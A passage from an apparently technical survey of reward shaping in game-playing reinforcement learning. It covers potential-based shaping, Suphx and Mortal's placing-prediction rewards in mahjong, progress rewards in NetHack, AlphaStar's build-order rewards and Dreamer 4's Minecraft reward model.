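A bad first estimate can slow learning. Wiewiora considers tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal. If the starting estimates are too low, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent keeps trying moves it has not yet tested. Human value can be too low where people usually misplay a winning position, so the agent may take a long time to discover the win.

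### Learned potentials

In a study of Yahtzee, Pape repeats a common warning that learning the potential could change the optimal policy "if not done carefully". The agent's network predicted its final score in the upper section of the scorecard, where 63 points earn a bonus of 35, and Pape built Φ from that prediction. Shaping helped the agent learn more quickly to get the bonus. But when Pape made the shaping very strong, the agent neglected the lower section and ignored Yahtzees, which are worth 50 points. Pape writes that learning the potential broke the theoretical guarantee and that this could explain the mixed results.

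Learning the potential does not by itself break the guarantee, as Devlin and Kudenko's work on changing potentials shows. The guarantee could fail at the end of the game, though, because Pape gives no rule that sets Φ to zero in the final position. If Φ kept its last value, the agent would have a permanent reward for scoring in the upper section. The printed formula multiplies the predicted upper score, capped at 63, by 35 and then by an adjustable weight. At a weight of 1, a few extra points in the upper section would outweigh a Yahtzee.

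This would explain why the agent ignored Yahtzees, but it is not the only possible explanation. Very large shaping rewards can mislead an agent early in training even when the guarantee holds. Pape also usually trained only one agent per setting, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The warning is therefore true of a learned potential in the same cases as of a handwritten one:

- the potential is not zero at the end of the game;
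- the agent gives up a different amount on leaving a state than it received on entering it;
- the potential depends on the chosen move and the agent does not correct for this;
- the discount factors do not match.

Müller and Kudenko's 2026 experiments show how much the guarantee helps when the learned model is poor. They trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as opening a window or pressing a button. The basic reward was 1 for each step with the object in its goal position and 0 otherwise. They used a vision language model, which takes both images and text, to label which image in a pair was closer to the goal. They then trained a second network on these labels to score individual images.

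The judgements were often wrong. Their accuracy on sample images from the seven tasks ranged from 48% to 75%, compared with 49.5% for always picking the same side. On the four tasks from one of the two test suites, the model picked the second image in at least 80% of comparisons.

The researchers then tested two ways of using the score, with five training runs for each. One added the score directly to the basic reward, and the other used it as a potential. The two versions did about equally well on two of the five main tasks. On the other three, the direct reward interfered with learning and could leave the agent with a suboptimal policy. The potential-based version improved on the basic reward in all five tasks, although it learned more slowly and less reliably in the harder kitchen scenes.

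They also replaced the vision model with a program whose accuracy they could set. Even when every label was wrong, so that the potential pointed away from the goal, the agent learned to pursue the basic reward. Labels that were at least 60% accurate clearly sped up learning. These were robot tasks without opponents, and the labels did not come from human game records, but the comparison between the two uses of one flawed model applies directly to an outcome model.

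A potential can also come from the agent's own games. Chen and Schomaker (2025), in *APF+*, counted the best 20% of an agent's episodes as good and the rest as bad, then sampled equally from both groups. They calculated a target for the potential of each state from the number of times it appeared in the good sample (N_g) and the bad sample (N_b):

P(s) = (N_g − N_b) / (N_g + N_b)

A state that appears 30 times in the good sample and 10 times in the bad one gets a value of 0.5. The method resembles an outcome model but uses the agent's results instead of people's, so it avoids the mismatch between human players and the agent. Early in training, however, it provides little information about states the agent has never reached. The agent did better with this shaping than without it in 14 of 20 Atari games.

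### Where training stops

The theorem is about optimal policies, but an agent has limited time to find one. Early in training it mostly follows Φ, because the wins that would correct it are rare. In the example of the blundered queen, the agent receives 0.405 immediately, but the matching loss may come 30 moves later. An agent that learns one step at a time has to pass this loss back through the positions in between before it stops giving up its queen. If training ends before then, the agent's final policy will depend partly on Φ.

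Even a perfect potential, which should make a problem easy, does not guarantee success in the available time. For the task of crossing a 25-by-25 grid, Müller and Kudenko (2025) set Φ equal to the true value of each state under best play. With this potential, every best move earns exactly 0 and every other move earns less.

The result depended on the agent's starting estimates. When they were all 1 or all −1, the agent did not reach the best policy in 100,000 steps. If the estimates start at 1, every move turns out worse than estimated, including the best one, so the agent has to try each of them, often several times. An agent that starts at −1 may keep repeating the first poor move it tries because the result is better than its estimate. When the estimates started at 0, the agent learned quickly, though its performance took much longer to become stable.

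Adding a constant to the potential function Φ in all non-final states can affect how quickly an agent learns, even though it doesn't change how those states rank against each other. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal. The agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched its starting value estimates.

On a version with a penalty of 1 per step, the matching constant caused a new problem. With starting estimates of 0 and γ = 0.95, it lowers every non-final potential by 20. Final potentials have to stay at zero, so the agent gains about 20 whenever an episode ends, whether it has reached the goal or run out of time. The agent learned very quickly in some runs, but in others it got stuck returning to a state where an earlier episode had been cut off. In theory it would eventually find the goal often enough to correct this, but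 it did not do so within the training budget.

Discounting makes it harder to reward small improvements. According to Müller and Kudenko, a positive potential gives a negative reward for any improvement smaller than

(1 − γ)/γ · Φ(s)

With γ = 0.99 and a predicted win chance of 90%, this threshold is about 0.9 percentage points. A good move that raises the prediction from 90% to 90.5% earns an added reward of −0.004. The best policy stays the same because a move that leaves the prediction at 90% earns even less, −0.009. But an agent whose starting estimates are 0 will at first learn to prefer moves it has not tried over the good move. This could happen often in a long game, where most moves change the prediction very little. Setting γ to 1 removes the effect.

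The size of the potential matters for the same reason. If a win is worth 1 and the starting estimates are 0, Müller and Kudenko's conditions require potentials between 0 and 1. A predicted chance of winning is already in this range. If a designer multiplied it by 10 to strengthen the guidance, an agent that won from a position rated at 90% would receive 1 − 9 = −8 for the winning move. Losing from the same position would bring −9, so winning would still be better, but a partly trained agent might learn to avoid ending the game. In their 2026 experiments, Müller and Kudenko kept the potential below 0.9 so that reaching the goal always earned a positive reward.

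Potential-based shaping may also bring little gain in learning speed over ordinary shaping. In 2023, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with it, but that the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to how strongly the designer scaled them.

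## Paying the agent for predicted results: the mahjong program Suphx

Potential-based shaping adds a prediction to the win signal, but Li and colleagues replaced the win signal with a prediction in Suphx, their program for four-player Japanese mahjong. During reinforcement learning, the agent's only reward was the change in a result predicted by a model trained on games between strong human players.

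### Rounds and placings

Each player starts a game with 25,000 points. In every round the players receive 13 tiles each, then take turns drawing and discarding until someone completes a hand or the tiles run out. If the winning tile came from the wall of undrawn tiles, the winner takes points from all three opponents. If it was another player's discard, the winner takes points only from that player, so a careless discard can lose many points. A game on Tenhou, a Japanese mahjong site with more than 350,000 active users, lasts about 8 to 12 rounds. The final reward depends only on how the four totals rank at the end.

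If a designer rewards every round with the game's final placing, a well-played round in a lost game gets the same low reward as a bad one. The designer can instead reward each round separately by the points won or lost in it, but good play can produce a negative score. Li and colleagues describe a leader in the last round or two who plays safe, and may even let the third- or fourth-placed player win the round, to protect first place.

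### The predictor

The Suphx team's solution was a model, Φ, that predicts the final reward from the rounds played so far. The inputs listed for each round are its score, the running totals, the dealer's position, the number of times the dealer has repeated, and the riichi bets (stakes that players put down when they declare a hand one tile short of complete). The listed inputs don't include the tiles. A two-layer recurrent network processes the rounds in order, carrying information forward from one to the next, and two further layers turn the result into a single number.

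Li and colleagues trained the model on the game logs of top human players on Tenhou by minimising

(1/N) Σ_i (1/K_i) Σ_j (Φ(x_i^1, …, x_i^j) − R_i)²

where N is the number of games, K_i is the number of rounds in game i, x_i^j describes round j of that game and R_i is the game's final reward. Dividing by K_i gives long and short games the same weight. Like other outcome models trained on squared error, Φ estimates human value, in this case the value of a standing between rounds.

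Predicting final placings was not new in mahjong. Mizukami and Tsuruoka (2015), in *Building Computer Mahjong Players Based on Expected Final Ranks*, had trained such models on game records, and their program used them in simulations to choose its moves. In Suphx the prediction moved from search into the reward. Writing Φ(x^k) for the prediction after k rounds, the reward for round k is

r_k = Φ(x^k) − Φ(x^{k−1})

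### What a risk costs

Li and colleagues do not state how much each placing was worth in training, but Tenhou's ranking points can illustrate the effect. In the site's top room, a player ranked 7 dan (the scale goes up to 10 dan) gains 90 points for first place, 45 for second and 0 for third, and loses 135 for fourth, according to Equim's *FAQ*, a help page for the game-review tool mjai-reviewer. Equim also wrote Mortal, an open-source mahjong program that uses the same kind of reward as Suphx.

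Suppose a player leads before the last round and has an 80% chance of finishing first, 15% of finishing second, 4% of finishing third and 1% of finishing last. The predicted result is

Φ = 0.80 × 90 + 0.15 × 45 + 0.04 × 0 − 0.01 × 135 = 77.4

The leader has a good hand but can complete it only by discarding dangerous tiles. If cautious play keeps the expected result at 77.4, winning the round and securing first place would gain 90 − 77.4 = 12.6, while giving an opponent the winning tile and falling to third would lose 77.4. The risk is then worth taking only if it succeeds more than 86% of the time. If the leader would fall to last place instead, the loss is 212.4 and the success rate has to be above about 94%.

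Given the same choice, an agent that maximises round scores would instead take the risk at any odds better than even, if it stood to win or lose 8,000 points and would score nothing by playing safe.

The prediction encourages a player who is far behind to try for larger hands. If the chances of finishing first, second, third and fourth are 2%, 5%, 13% and 80%, Φ is about −104. A low-scoring win that ends the game with the player in last place has a positive round score but a reward of −31. A larger hand that lifts the player to third has a reward of 104. If the larger hand fails, the player still finishes last and the reward is again −31, so trying for it is better than taking the low-scoring win, however small the chance of success.

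Earlier in the game, the two rewards are closer. In an example from Equim, the players have 29,000, 14,200, 27,200 and 29,600 points at the start of a game's second half. Mortal's predictor gives the player with 14,200 a 65% chance of finishing last. Weighted by the ranking points above, the four predicted results are about 27, −77, 16 and 34. Each 1,000 points of score corresponds to about 7 ranking points between the two lowest totals, and to about 6 between the second- and third-lowest. This is a single example, and seating also affects the predictions, but it suggests that round scores are a reasonable guide until the last few rounds. Li and colleagues illustrate placing-based decisions with two detailed game positions, both from the last round.

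### What became of the win signal

Suphx's agent never receives the final reward R separately. Whether it still learns to maximise R depends on how the training algorithm adds up the rewards.

Suppose first that it adds up the rewards of the whole game. All the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves

Φ(x^K) − Φ(x^0)

for a game of K rounds. If the last prediction equals the actual result, the return is R minus the constant Φ(x^0), and the agent still has the right objective. This is the same return that it would get from the win signal with potential-based shaping, where the last round would bring R and take back Φ(x^{K−1}).

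The last prediction is still a network's output, though, so it may not equal the result exactly. The training data include every game's final standing and result, so a well-trained network should come close in most cases, but narrow finishes are harder to predict. If two players end on 30,100 and 30,000 points, one gets 90 ranking points and the other 45, but a network that responds smoothly to the totals might predict about 67 for both. The agent would then get almost no reward for the 100 points that decided first place.

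A designer can remove this problem by using the actual result for the last value. *Efficient Performance Estimation for Mahjong Players* (大神, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tokyo, does this. It values each round using the same differences between predictions, but fixes the value before the first round at 2.5, the average placing, and the value after the last round at the player's actual placing. The round values then add up to the actual placing minus 2.5, whatever the predictor's errors. The thesis used this method to measure players' skill from fewer games, not to train an agent.

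If the algorithm optimises each round alone, the agent can only affect Φ(x^k), because Φ(x^{k−1}) is already settled when round k begins. It therefore learns to end the round in the standing with the highest value for human players, which can differ from the best standing for the agent.

Suppose that in the second-to-last round, cautious play leads to a narrow second place, from which strong human players average 50 ranking points. The agent defends better than they do and would average 60. A gamble leads to standings worth 54 on average, both for people and for the agent. If each round counts alone, the agent learns to gamble, because 54 is more than 50. If the rewards of both rounds count, the agent learns to play cautiously, because it gives up 4 points in this round but gains 10 more than predicted in the next.

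Li and colleagues do not say which version they used. Their wording suggests the second, because they want to measure the performance of each round separately and they call the difference "the reward of the k-th round". But they also write that the predictor lets the agent maximise the final game reward, and they do not define where an episode ends. If Suphx optimised each round alone, then in every round except the last it maximised an estimate of the final reward, and that estimate was learned from human games.

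Mortal's version is clearer. Equim defines Φ_k as the expected ranking points at the start of round k and gives the training target for a move in that round as Φ_{k+1} − Φ_k. Later rounds affect this target only through the prediction. The FAQ does not define Φ_{k+1} for the last round, which has no round after it. Using the ranking points for the actual final placing would make the reward for that round exact.

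Mortal also has a hand-written rule for the last round, which stops it from declaring a win that would leave it in last place. Declining such a win cannot reduce its ranking points, because no placing is lower, and it keeps the chance of a bigger win. Equim explains that this rule can be the reason when a displayed decision differs from the network's top-rated action. In those cases, the network had rated a win that guaranteed last place above declining it. Suphx has the same rule. In earlier rounds, Suphx always declares a win when it can, so neither the predictor nor the training influences that decision.

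### Why the prediction is hard to exploit

An agent trained with a value model learned from human games can be drawn to positions that the model overrates, such as those after an unsound queen sacrifice in chess. The design of Suphx makes this less likely because its model evaluates only the standing between rounds, when the players shuffle all the tiles. The previous round's hands cannot affect what happens next, so there is no hidden tactical detail for the model to miss. Two standings with the same totals, dealer and bets offer the same players the same prospects.

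An agent also has little freedom to create unfamiliar inputs, because a standing consists of a few numbers and the logs of top players contain many games with similar ones. Very lopsided totals are rarer, so predictions for them may be poor, but a player usually reaches them only once the placing is fairly clear.

Even a good predictor leaves much of the result uncertain. 大神 trained a predictor on Tenhou games from 2011 to 2014, with the four placings coded as −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Its mean squared error on new games was 0.77, compared with 1.25 for always predicting the midpoint, 0, so the model explained about 38% of the variance. Most of its 1,165 inputs indicate whether common winning hands would change the order of the players, so the network gets direct information about the thresholds between placings. Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from tiles that nobody has drawn yet,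 so it is not necessarily a fault in the reward.

### The comparison with round scores

Suphx uses five networks. One chooses which tile to discard, and the other four decide whether to declare riichi or to form each of three kinds of set. Li and colleagues first trained all five to imitate top players. The discard network chose the same tile as the human player in 76.7% of its test positions. In their self-play experiments, they improved only the discard network.

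The experiments included two agents that differed in their rewards:

- RL-basic, which received the round score;
- RL-1, which received the change in predicted final reward.

Each agent trained on 1.5 million games, which took two days on 44 graphics processors. The researchers then generated one million games at random and had each agent play them against three copies of a weak, under-trained imitation agent.

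They measured strength by Tenhou's stable rank, which for the site's expert room is

(5n_1 + 2n_2) / n_4 − 2

where n_1, n_2 and n_4 are the numbers of first, second and last places. It corresponds to the grade at which a player's gains and losses of ranking points would balance. Third places do not appear in the formula, so turning last places into third places raises the stable rank.

RL-1 achieved a higher stable rank than RL-basic, which ranked above the imitation agent. The paper presents the results as box plots and gives no figures for the gaps. Each box summarises 1,000 random samples of 800,000 games from the same million. The samples overlap heavily, so the boxes show less variation than fresh sets of a million games would. They also don't measure how much the result would change if the researchers trained the same agent again, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

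The comparison supports the claim that predicted placing is a better reward than round score when placing is the goal. It does not show that predicted placing is a better reward than actual final placing, because none of the agents trained on actual placings. Such an agent would have had the right objective but a noisier reward, so it might have learned more slowly than RL-1, though it might still have caught up within 1.5 million games.

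Li and colleagues also describe a last-round position in which their agent has a big lead and a good hand. RL-basic keeps the hand on course to win by discarding a tile that no player has discarded in the round and that could complete an opponent's hand. RL-1 discards a tile that another player has just discarded safely, as one would expect from the 6-to-1 odds. But the game ends with this round, so a correct last prediction is the result itself. The position is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent does when its reward depends on how people would play later rounds.

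### The results on Tenhou

Suphx played 5,760 games against people in Tenhou's expert room and reached a stable rank of 8.74. Top human players, who had all reached 10 dan at some point, had a combined stable rank of 7.46 over 8,031 games in the same room. Two earlier programs, Bakuuchi and NAGA, had stable ranks of 6.59 and 6.64. If the games are independent, the standard error of the 1.28-dan gap between Suphx and the top humans is roughly half a dan, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

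The human figure is an imperfect comparison because, after reaching 10 dan, these players were mostly in a different room and only occasionally played in the expert room. Li and colleagues therefore pooled their games and treated them as one player.

Suphx finished last in 18.7% of its games, against 20.5% for the top humans. The gap in first places was smaller, at 29.3% against 28.0%. If Suphx had finished last as often as the humans, with its shares of first and second places unchanged, its stable rank would have been about 7.8, so most of its advantage came from avoiding last place. It won slightly fewer rounds than Bakuuchi (22.8% against 23.1%) but gave opponents their winning tile less often (10.1% against 12.2%). An agent rewarded for its placing should produce results like these, since it has reason to give up some rounds.

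But other parts of Suphx could have produced the same profile. The version on Tenhou had trained on about 2.5 million games, not 1.5 million. It also used oracle guiding, in which the agent starts training able to see the opponents' hands and the undrawn tiles, then gradually loses this information. In the offline tests, adding oracle guiding to RL-1 improved performance further. All the versions also started by imitating top players, and their inputs included over 100 features that estimate the chance and value of possible winning hands. Neither Bakuuchi nor NAGA used reinforcement learning, so comparing them with Suphx cannot isolate the effect of the reward either.

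### Earlier rounds and luck

If the players are copies of the same agent, the current standing should be enough to predict the final placing. The tiles are new each round, so it makes no difference whether a player with 30,000 points has led all along or has just recovered from last place. Suphx's predictor still takes every earlier round as input. In *Why we need the features of all rounds to predict the final reward*, a discussion in Mortal's GitHub repository, the user wongsingfo asked why Mortal does the same. One reply, evidently from Mortal's developer, was that Mortal had followed Suphx because the method had worked for Suphx. Another suggested that players tend to keep the same strategy, so earlier rounds help to predict how they will play.

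That may improve predictions for human games, but in self-play the model can mistake a lucky copy of the agent for a stronger player, the same error that the score causes in Rocket League. The agent's reward for a good round is then larger than the improvement in its standing justifies, and its penalty for a bad round is also too large.

Dropping the earlier rounds reduces this error but does not remove it, because the current totals are also evidence of skill. 大神's predictor, for example, uses only the current standing, but among human players the leader is still more likely to be the strongest. The error is probably small at the top level, where players differ so little in skill that a few rounds are very weak evidence of who is better. In the thesis's data from Tenhou's top room, the most active players had average placings between about 2.4 and 2.55 over thousands of games, where 2.5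 is average.

Li and colleagues point out that another weakness of the predictor is that it ignores luck in the deal. A player who wins with an excellent starting hand gets the same reward as one who reaches the same standing with a poor hand. They suggest measuring how difficult a round was, for instance by comparing the players' starting hands, and giving more reward for winning a difficult one.

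This luck adds noise to the reward, which slows learning, but it does not bias the agent towards bad moves because the agent has no control over its starting hand. Subtracting an estimate of the luck from the reward would reduce the noise without changing the best play. Multiplying the reward by a measure of difficulty would be riskier. The agent cannot see its opponents' hands, so it has to choose moves that do well on average over the hands they might hold. Multiplying would give some of those hands extra weight, which could change which move is best.

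The starting hand may also be a smaller source of luck than suggested. 大神 found that correcting players' results for the tiles they drew during play reduced the variance of their placings by 39.9%, while correcting for the starting hand reduced it by only 3.1%. The starting-hand correction compared each hand with just five random alternatives, so it may have missed part of the effect.

### What later programs kept

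Mortal uses the same reward as Suphx, but its predictor has a different output and it uses a different learning algorithm. Suphx's model predicts the final reward directly, so changing the value of a placing means retraining it. Mortal's model predicts the chances of the four placings, and the designer can apply any set of points afterwards. Equim notes that the points may vary during training. This is useful on Tenhou, where the penalty for last place depends on rank: a 10-dan player loses 180 points and a 7-dan player loses 135.

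Suphx learns by adjusting the probabilities of its moves directly (a policy-based method), while Mortal learns by estimating the value of each move (a value-based method). In *The policy-based version of Mortal has been open-sourced*, another discussion in Mortal's repository, its developer reports trying policy-based methods for several months before the first version. None of them beat the baseline, and simple value-based methods worked better. Other developers later released a policy-based version of Mortal, so this developer's experience is not a general rule for mahjong.

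The test agent in *Mahjax* (2026), a mahjong simulator, avoids the problem of linking rounds to placings by training on single rounds. It first learns to imitate a rule-based player, and a penalty then keeps it close to that imitation policy. It placed better on average than three copies of the imitation policy, but players in a single-round game never have to protect a lead from earlier rounds.

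*Policy Improvement with Style-Specific Demonstrations* (2025) uses hand-written rewards for a Chinese form of the game. The agent gets 0.07 whenever its hand moves a step closer to completion and loses 0.07 whenever it moves a step away. A win adds 0.6 or 0.8, depending on where the last tile came from, and a loss subtracts 0.2, or 0.5 if the agent discarded the winning tile. These rewards concern the current hand and don't include a prediction of the final placing.

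Training on human games can still produce a strong program without further self-play. *Mortal-S42* uses the network design of Mortal's fourth version and learned entirely from recorded games, beginning with about 1.1 million from Tenhou's top room. Its last training stage combined a cautious form of value learning with an extra task of predicting the next rank. In two tests of 2,000 games each, it placed slightly better on average than two existing Mortal models, but both differences were within the margin of error. Its developers warn that the values it gives to moves are not calibrated chances of winning.

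Reinforcement learning was less successful for *TanyaoDojo*, a mahjong program built from scratch. Its developers tested it against three copies of Mortal's fourth version, awarding 90, 45, 0 and −135 points for first to fourth place. The best imitation network averaged −4.66 points per game over 100,000 games, while an agent that continued with self-play averaged −8.38 over 4,000. During that agent's training, a critic that could see all four hands reduced its prediction error by a factor of about 100, yet the agent became about 3.2 points weaker. This was one of four failed attempts in a row. The developers suspect that the problem is in how the learning signal changes the policy, not in how accurately the critic predicts results.

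## Rewards learned from how people play rather than from who wins

The Suphx team needed the final result of every recorded game to train its predictor. Results are less useful when hardly anyone wins, as in NetHack, a text-based game in which players explore a randomly generated dungeon. *Accelerating exploration and representation learning with offline pre-training* (Mazoure, Bruce and colleagues, 2023) puts the share of players who can finish it at around 1%. An outcome model fitted to ordinary NetHack records would be trained almost entirely on losses, so it could barely distinguish a good opening from a bad one. But the same records contain plenty of information about how people explore, fight and find the stairs, and a designer can base a reward on that instead.

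### Resemblance, progress and copying

Rewards learned from how people play come in two forms, neither of which depends on who won. A resemblance reward is high when the agent's play looks like the play in the records. A progress reward is high when the agent moves forward along the course that recorded games usually take. If strong chess players often choose an opening that scores slightly below average, an outcome model rates it low, but a resemblance reward favours it because it is common.

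Both also differ from copying moves, which researchers call behavioural cloning. Cloning trains the policy to assign a high probability to the recorded move in each recorded position. It requires a record of the moves, and it provides no training in positions that people never reached. An agent trained with a reward learns by trial and error, so it can discover good moves that nobody in the records made.

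Two resemblance rewards show how this works when the recordings contain only what was on the screen. GAIfO trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and rewards the agent according to the probability that its step came from an expert. FORM trains one model to predict the expert's next screen and another to predict the agent's. Its reward is

log p_expert(s' | s) − log p_agent(s' | s)

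If the experts' model gives the next screen a probability of 0.2 and the agent's model gives it 0.1, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. When the agent's play matches the experts' exactly, the reward is zero.

### Predicting the time between two screens

In *Learning About Progress From Experts*, Bruce, Anand and colleagues (2023) developed a progress reward for NetHack and called the method Explore Like Experts (ELE). They took recordings from a public server of about 7 million games of very uneven quality, including games by beginners and scripted bots. They chose players by a community ranking that gives one point for a player's first win with a type of character, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. The ten top-ranked players supplied 16,478 sessions with about 184 million steps. Winning therefore influenced which players were in the data, but the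 model received no information about which of their games they won.

The model looks at two screens from the same session, s_i and s_j, and predicts how far apart they are in time. Its target is

y = sgn(j − i) · log(1 + |j − i|)

where sgn is +1 if the second screen came later and −1 if it came earlier. A gap of 8 steps has a target of about 2.2, and a gap of 1,000 steps has one of about 6.9. The logarithm stops the longest gaps, which in training went up to 10,000 steps, from dominating the squared error.

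Bruce and colleagues then froze the model and converted its predictions back into steps. Let D(s_{t−8}, s_t) be the predicted number of steps between the agent's screen eight steps ago and its current one. The agent's total reward at step t is

r_t + 0.01 · D(s_{t−8}, s_t)

where r_t is the reward from the task. An agent that advances at the experts' pace has D near 8 and earns an extra 0.08. If it finds the stairs and, within eight steps, reaches a screen that experts typically reach after 60, it earns about 0.6. Standing still earns roughly nothing because the two screens are the same, and going backwards can bring a penalty.

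The researchers also tried measuring progress from the first screen of the game, D(s_0, s_t). This did poorly, and they found that predictions over such long gaps were very noisy. Measuring from the start also rewards stalling in an advanced position. A third version used the change in D from one step to the next, and its results fell between those of the other two.

The recorded players do not have to be efficient. In a test on a 200-by-200 grid, the demonstrator moved at random 97.5% of the time and took the best step the other 2.5%. Averaged over many attempts, its movement still pointed towards the goal. An agent rewarded for progress found much more direct routes than the demonstrator's. Without the progress reward, the same agent was still far from the shortest path after 20,000 episodes.

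### Results in NetHack

The experiments covered seven tasks. Two gave frequent rewards. Score rewarded increases in the game's score, and Scout gave a reward of 1 for each newly revealed tile of the dungeon. The other five gave a single reward of 1,000 when the agent reached a goal, then ended the episode. The goals were to reach the second or fourth level of the dungeon, reach the second or fourth experience level, or find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. An intermediate human player found the Oracle in 48.2% of 170 games.

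All the agents used the same learning algorithm, Muesli, and trained for a billion steps, with five runs per setting. Besides plain Muesli, Bruce and colleagues compared ELE with four additions to it:

- FORM and GAIfO, the two resemblance rewards;
- BCO, which infers the missing moves in the recordings and then clones them;
- RND, which uses no human data and rewards the agent for seeing unfamiliar screens.

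On four of the five tasks with a single reward, only ELE earned anything. On Score and Scout, it did about as well as the other methods. In comparisons of randomly drawn runs across all tasks, ELE beat FORM about 70% of the time and each other method at least 85% of the time.

FORM was the closest competitor, but it had to model the exact next screen. Bruce and colleagues point out that this is very hard because ten experts play in ten different ways and nobody can predict what lies behind an unopened door. ELE's model also made large errors, with only about 55% of its predictions within 50% of the true gap. But the agent only needs the direction of progress, which is easier to learn than what an expert would do next.

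More data did not always help. Recordings from the top 100 players contain about three times as many steps as those from the top ten, but the top ten's recordings gave the best results on the Oracle task. They also had the largest share of early-game play, and all seven tasks take place in the early game. The experiments show that progress rewards help an agent reach early milestones, but the agents were a long way from winning NetHack, so the results do not show that these rewards make an agent better at finishing the game.

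The learned reward was small enough to limit the damage it could do on tasks that gave a reward of 1,000. With the paper's discount factor of 0.997, earning 0.08 per step for ever is worth only about 27. For endless exploration to be worth more than finding the Oracle, the agent would have to earn 3 per step, which means making about 300 steps' worth of human progress every eight steps. The learned reward is not potential-based, so this protection is not guaranteed in other tasks.

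Mazoure and colleagues, a group that includes all four people who wrote the first paper, later trained the agents for 200 million steps on most tasks, a fifth as many as in the first study. ELE still did better than plain Muesli on the tasks with a single reward, but it did worse on Score and Scout. It had roughly matched Muesli on those two tasks with the first study's longer training, so the progress reward may mainly slow learning where the task already provides frequent rewards.

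It is not obvious why a reward for progress should help on the Score task. A typical good run earned nearly 3 points per step, and progress at the human pace would add only about 3% to that, though the agents made progress faster than people. Mazoure and colleagues suspected that ELE wastes information by reducing the whole data set to a single number. They therefore also used the same recordings to train the part of the agent's network that interprets the screen, by teaching it to pick out which of several screens came soon after a given one.

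Pre-training improved plain Muesli and ELE on Score and Scout, and it sped up ELE's learning on the other five tasks. Without the progress reward, the pre-trained agent still struggled on tasks with a single reward. The researchers concluded that the progress reward helps an agent find the task's reward, while pre-training helps it use that reward once found.

### Build orders in StarCraft II

In NetHack, the human records helped agents that could not find any reward. In StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players build bases and armies, an agent can win games early in training and then get stuck with one way of playing. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it uses them badly and loses, so rewarding only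 wins discourages it from learning to use them well.

The researchers who built AlphaStar, a StarCraft II agent, drew strategies from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Each strategy consisted of a build order (the first 20 buildings and units the player made, in sequence) and a list of the units, buildings, upgrades and effects present at any time in the game. During training, the researchers sampled a strategy at random, gave it to the agent as an input and rewarded the agent for following it.

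They used edit distance to measure how closely the agent followed the build order. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. If the human built A, B, C, D and the agent built A, C, D, the distance is 1, although comparing the sequences position by position would find a difference everywhere after A. For the second part they used Hamming distance, which counts the entries that differ between two lists of the same length. If the human used tanks and medics and the agent used tanks and aircraft, the distance is 2, one for the missing medics and one for the extra aircraft.

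These resemblance rewards were mostly designed by hand. The targets come from human games, but Vinyals and colleagues chose what to compare and how to measure it, which they acknowledge took knowledge of the game. The agent also received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, without discounting. Each of the two resemblance rewards was active only 25% of the time and had its own value function.

The agent was rewarded for following a sampled strategy even if the strategy was poor. Because it received the strategy as an input, it could learn to follow a bad one when assigned it without adopting it in general. In other training games, and in online games against people, it had no assigned strategy and chose its own. Its final version ranked above 99.8% of active players online.

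To find out how much the human data contributed, Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of AlphaStar in a simpler setting, with one map and one of the game's three races. They rated these versions on an Elo scale where a bot that never acts scores 0.

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
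| The same, with a penalty for departing from that policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with the sampled strategies | 1,540 |

Without human games, reinforcement learning produced an agent weaker than the game's "Very Easy" bot, which was rated 418. Most of the improvement came from imitation and the penalty. The sampled strategies added 140 points, which by the paper's rating formula means winning about 60% of games against the version without them.

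That last step combines two changes, because the agent was both told the strategy and rewarded for following it. The resemblance rewards may have produced all of the 140 points or only a few. The test opponents also included agents trained to follow particular human strategies, and a version of AlphaStar that had practised a wide range of human strategies would have an advantage against them. The test is reasonable for an agent meant to play against people, but it doesn't measure how close the agent comes to perfect play.

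### Recognising events in Minecraft

Dreamer 4, a more recent system, uses human recordings to teach an agent when it has completed a task. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes how the agent learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, a building and survival game, without playing the game during training. The researchers used recordings of 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors to train a world model, a network that generates the next video frame when given an action. The agent then practised inside this generated video.

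The real game can signal that a player has mined a diamond, but generated video has no such signal, so the agent needs a learned reward. The contractors' recordings include a log of events, which Hafner and colleagues used to mark when players completed each of 20 tasks, such as mining coal or crafting a stone pickaxe. They trained the reward model to predict these marks for the current frame and the next eight, given the video and the task.

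The model learned from the records to recognise a completed task, but the researchers chose which tasks mattered and the order in which the agent should attempt them, so in that respect the reward is hand-designed. It does not measure resemblance to human play, progress along a typical game or the chance of winning.

The comparison that best isolates the effect of this reward is between Dreamer 4 and the same network before reinforcement learning, when it had only cloned the contractors' actions. Each played 1,000 one-hour episodes in the real game:

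- the success rate for an iron ingot rose from 27.8% to 39.5%;
- for an iron pickaxe it rose from 16.9% to 29.0%;
- for a diamond it rose from 0 to 0.7%, or seven episodes.

The agent's average time to an iron pickaxe in successful episodes also fell, from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The final agent improved on the cloned policy mainly where that policy often failed. On the six easiest items, where the cloned policy already succeeded at least 97% of the time, success rates fell by up to 1.3 percentage points.

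An earlier version of Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), found diamonds in Minecraft without any human recordings. But it learned by playing the actual game and had simplified crafting commands, while Dreamer 4 had to use the game's menus with a mouse. Recordings matter most where practice in the real environment is expensive or dangerous, as in robotics, the application Hafner and colleagues have in mind.

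They also faced a version of the selection problem that affects outcome models. Half of their training clips were chosen because they showed a player completing a task, so a world model trained on them would generate successes too often, just as a model of human chess results can overestimate how well queen sacrifices work. They therefore trained the video prediction only on the other half, which they had sampled evenly from all the recordings.

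### When time passes without progress

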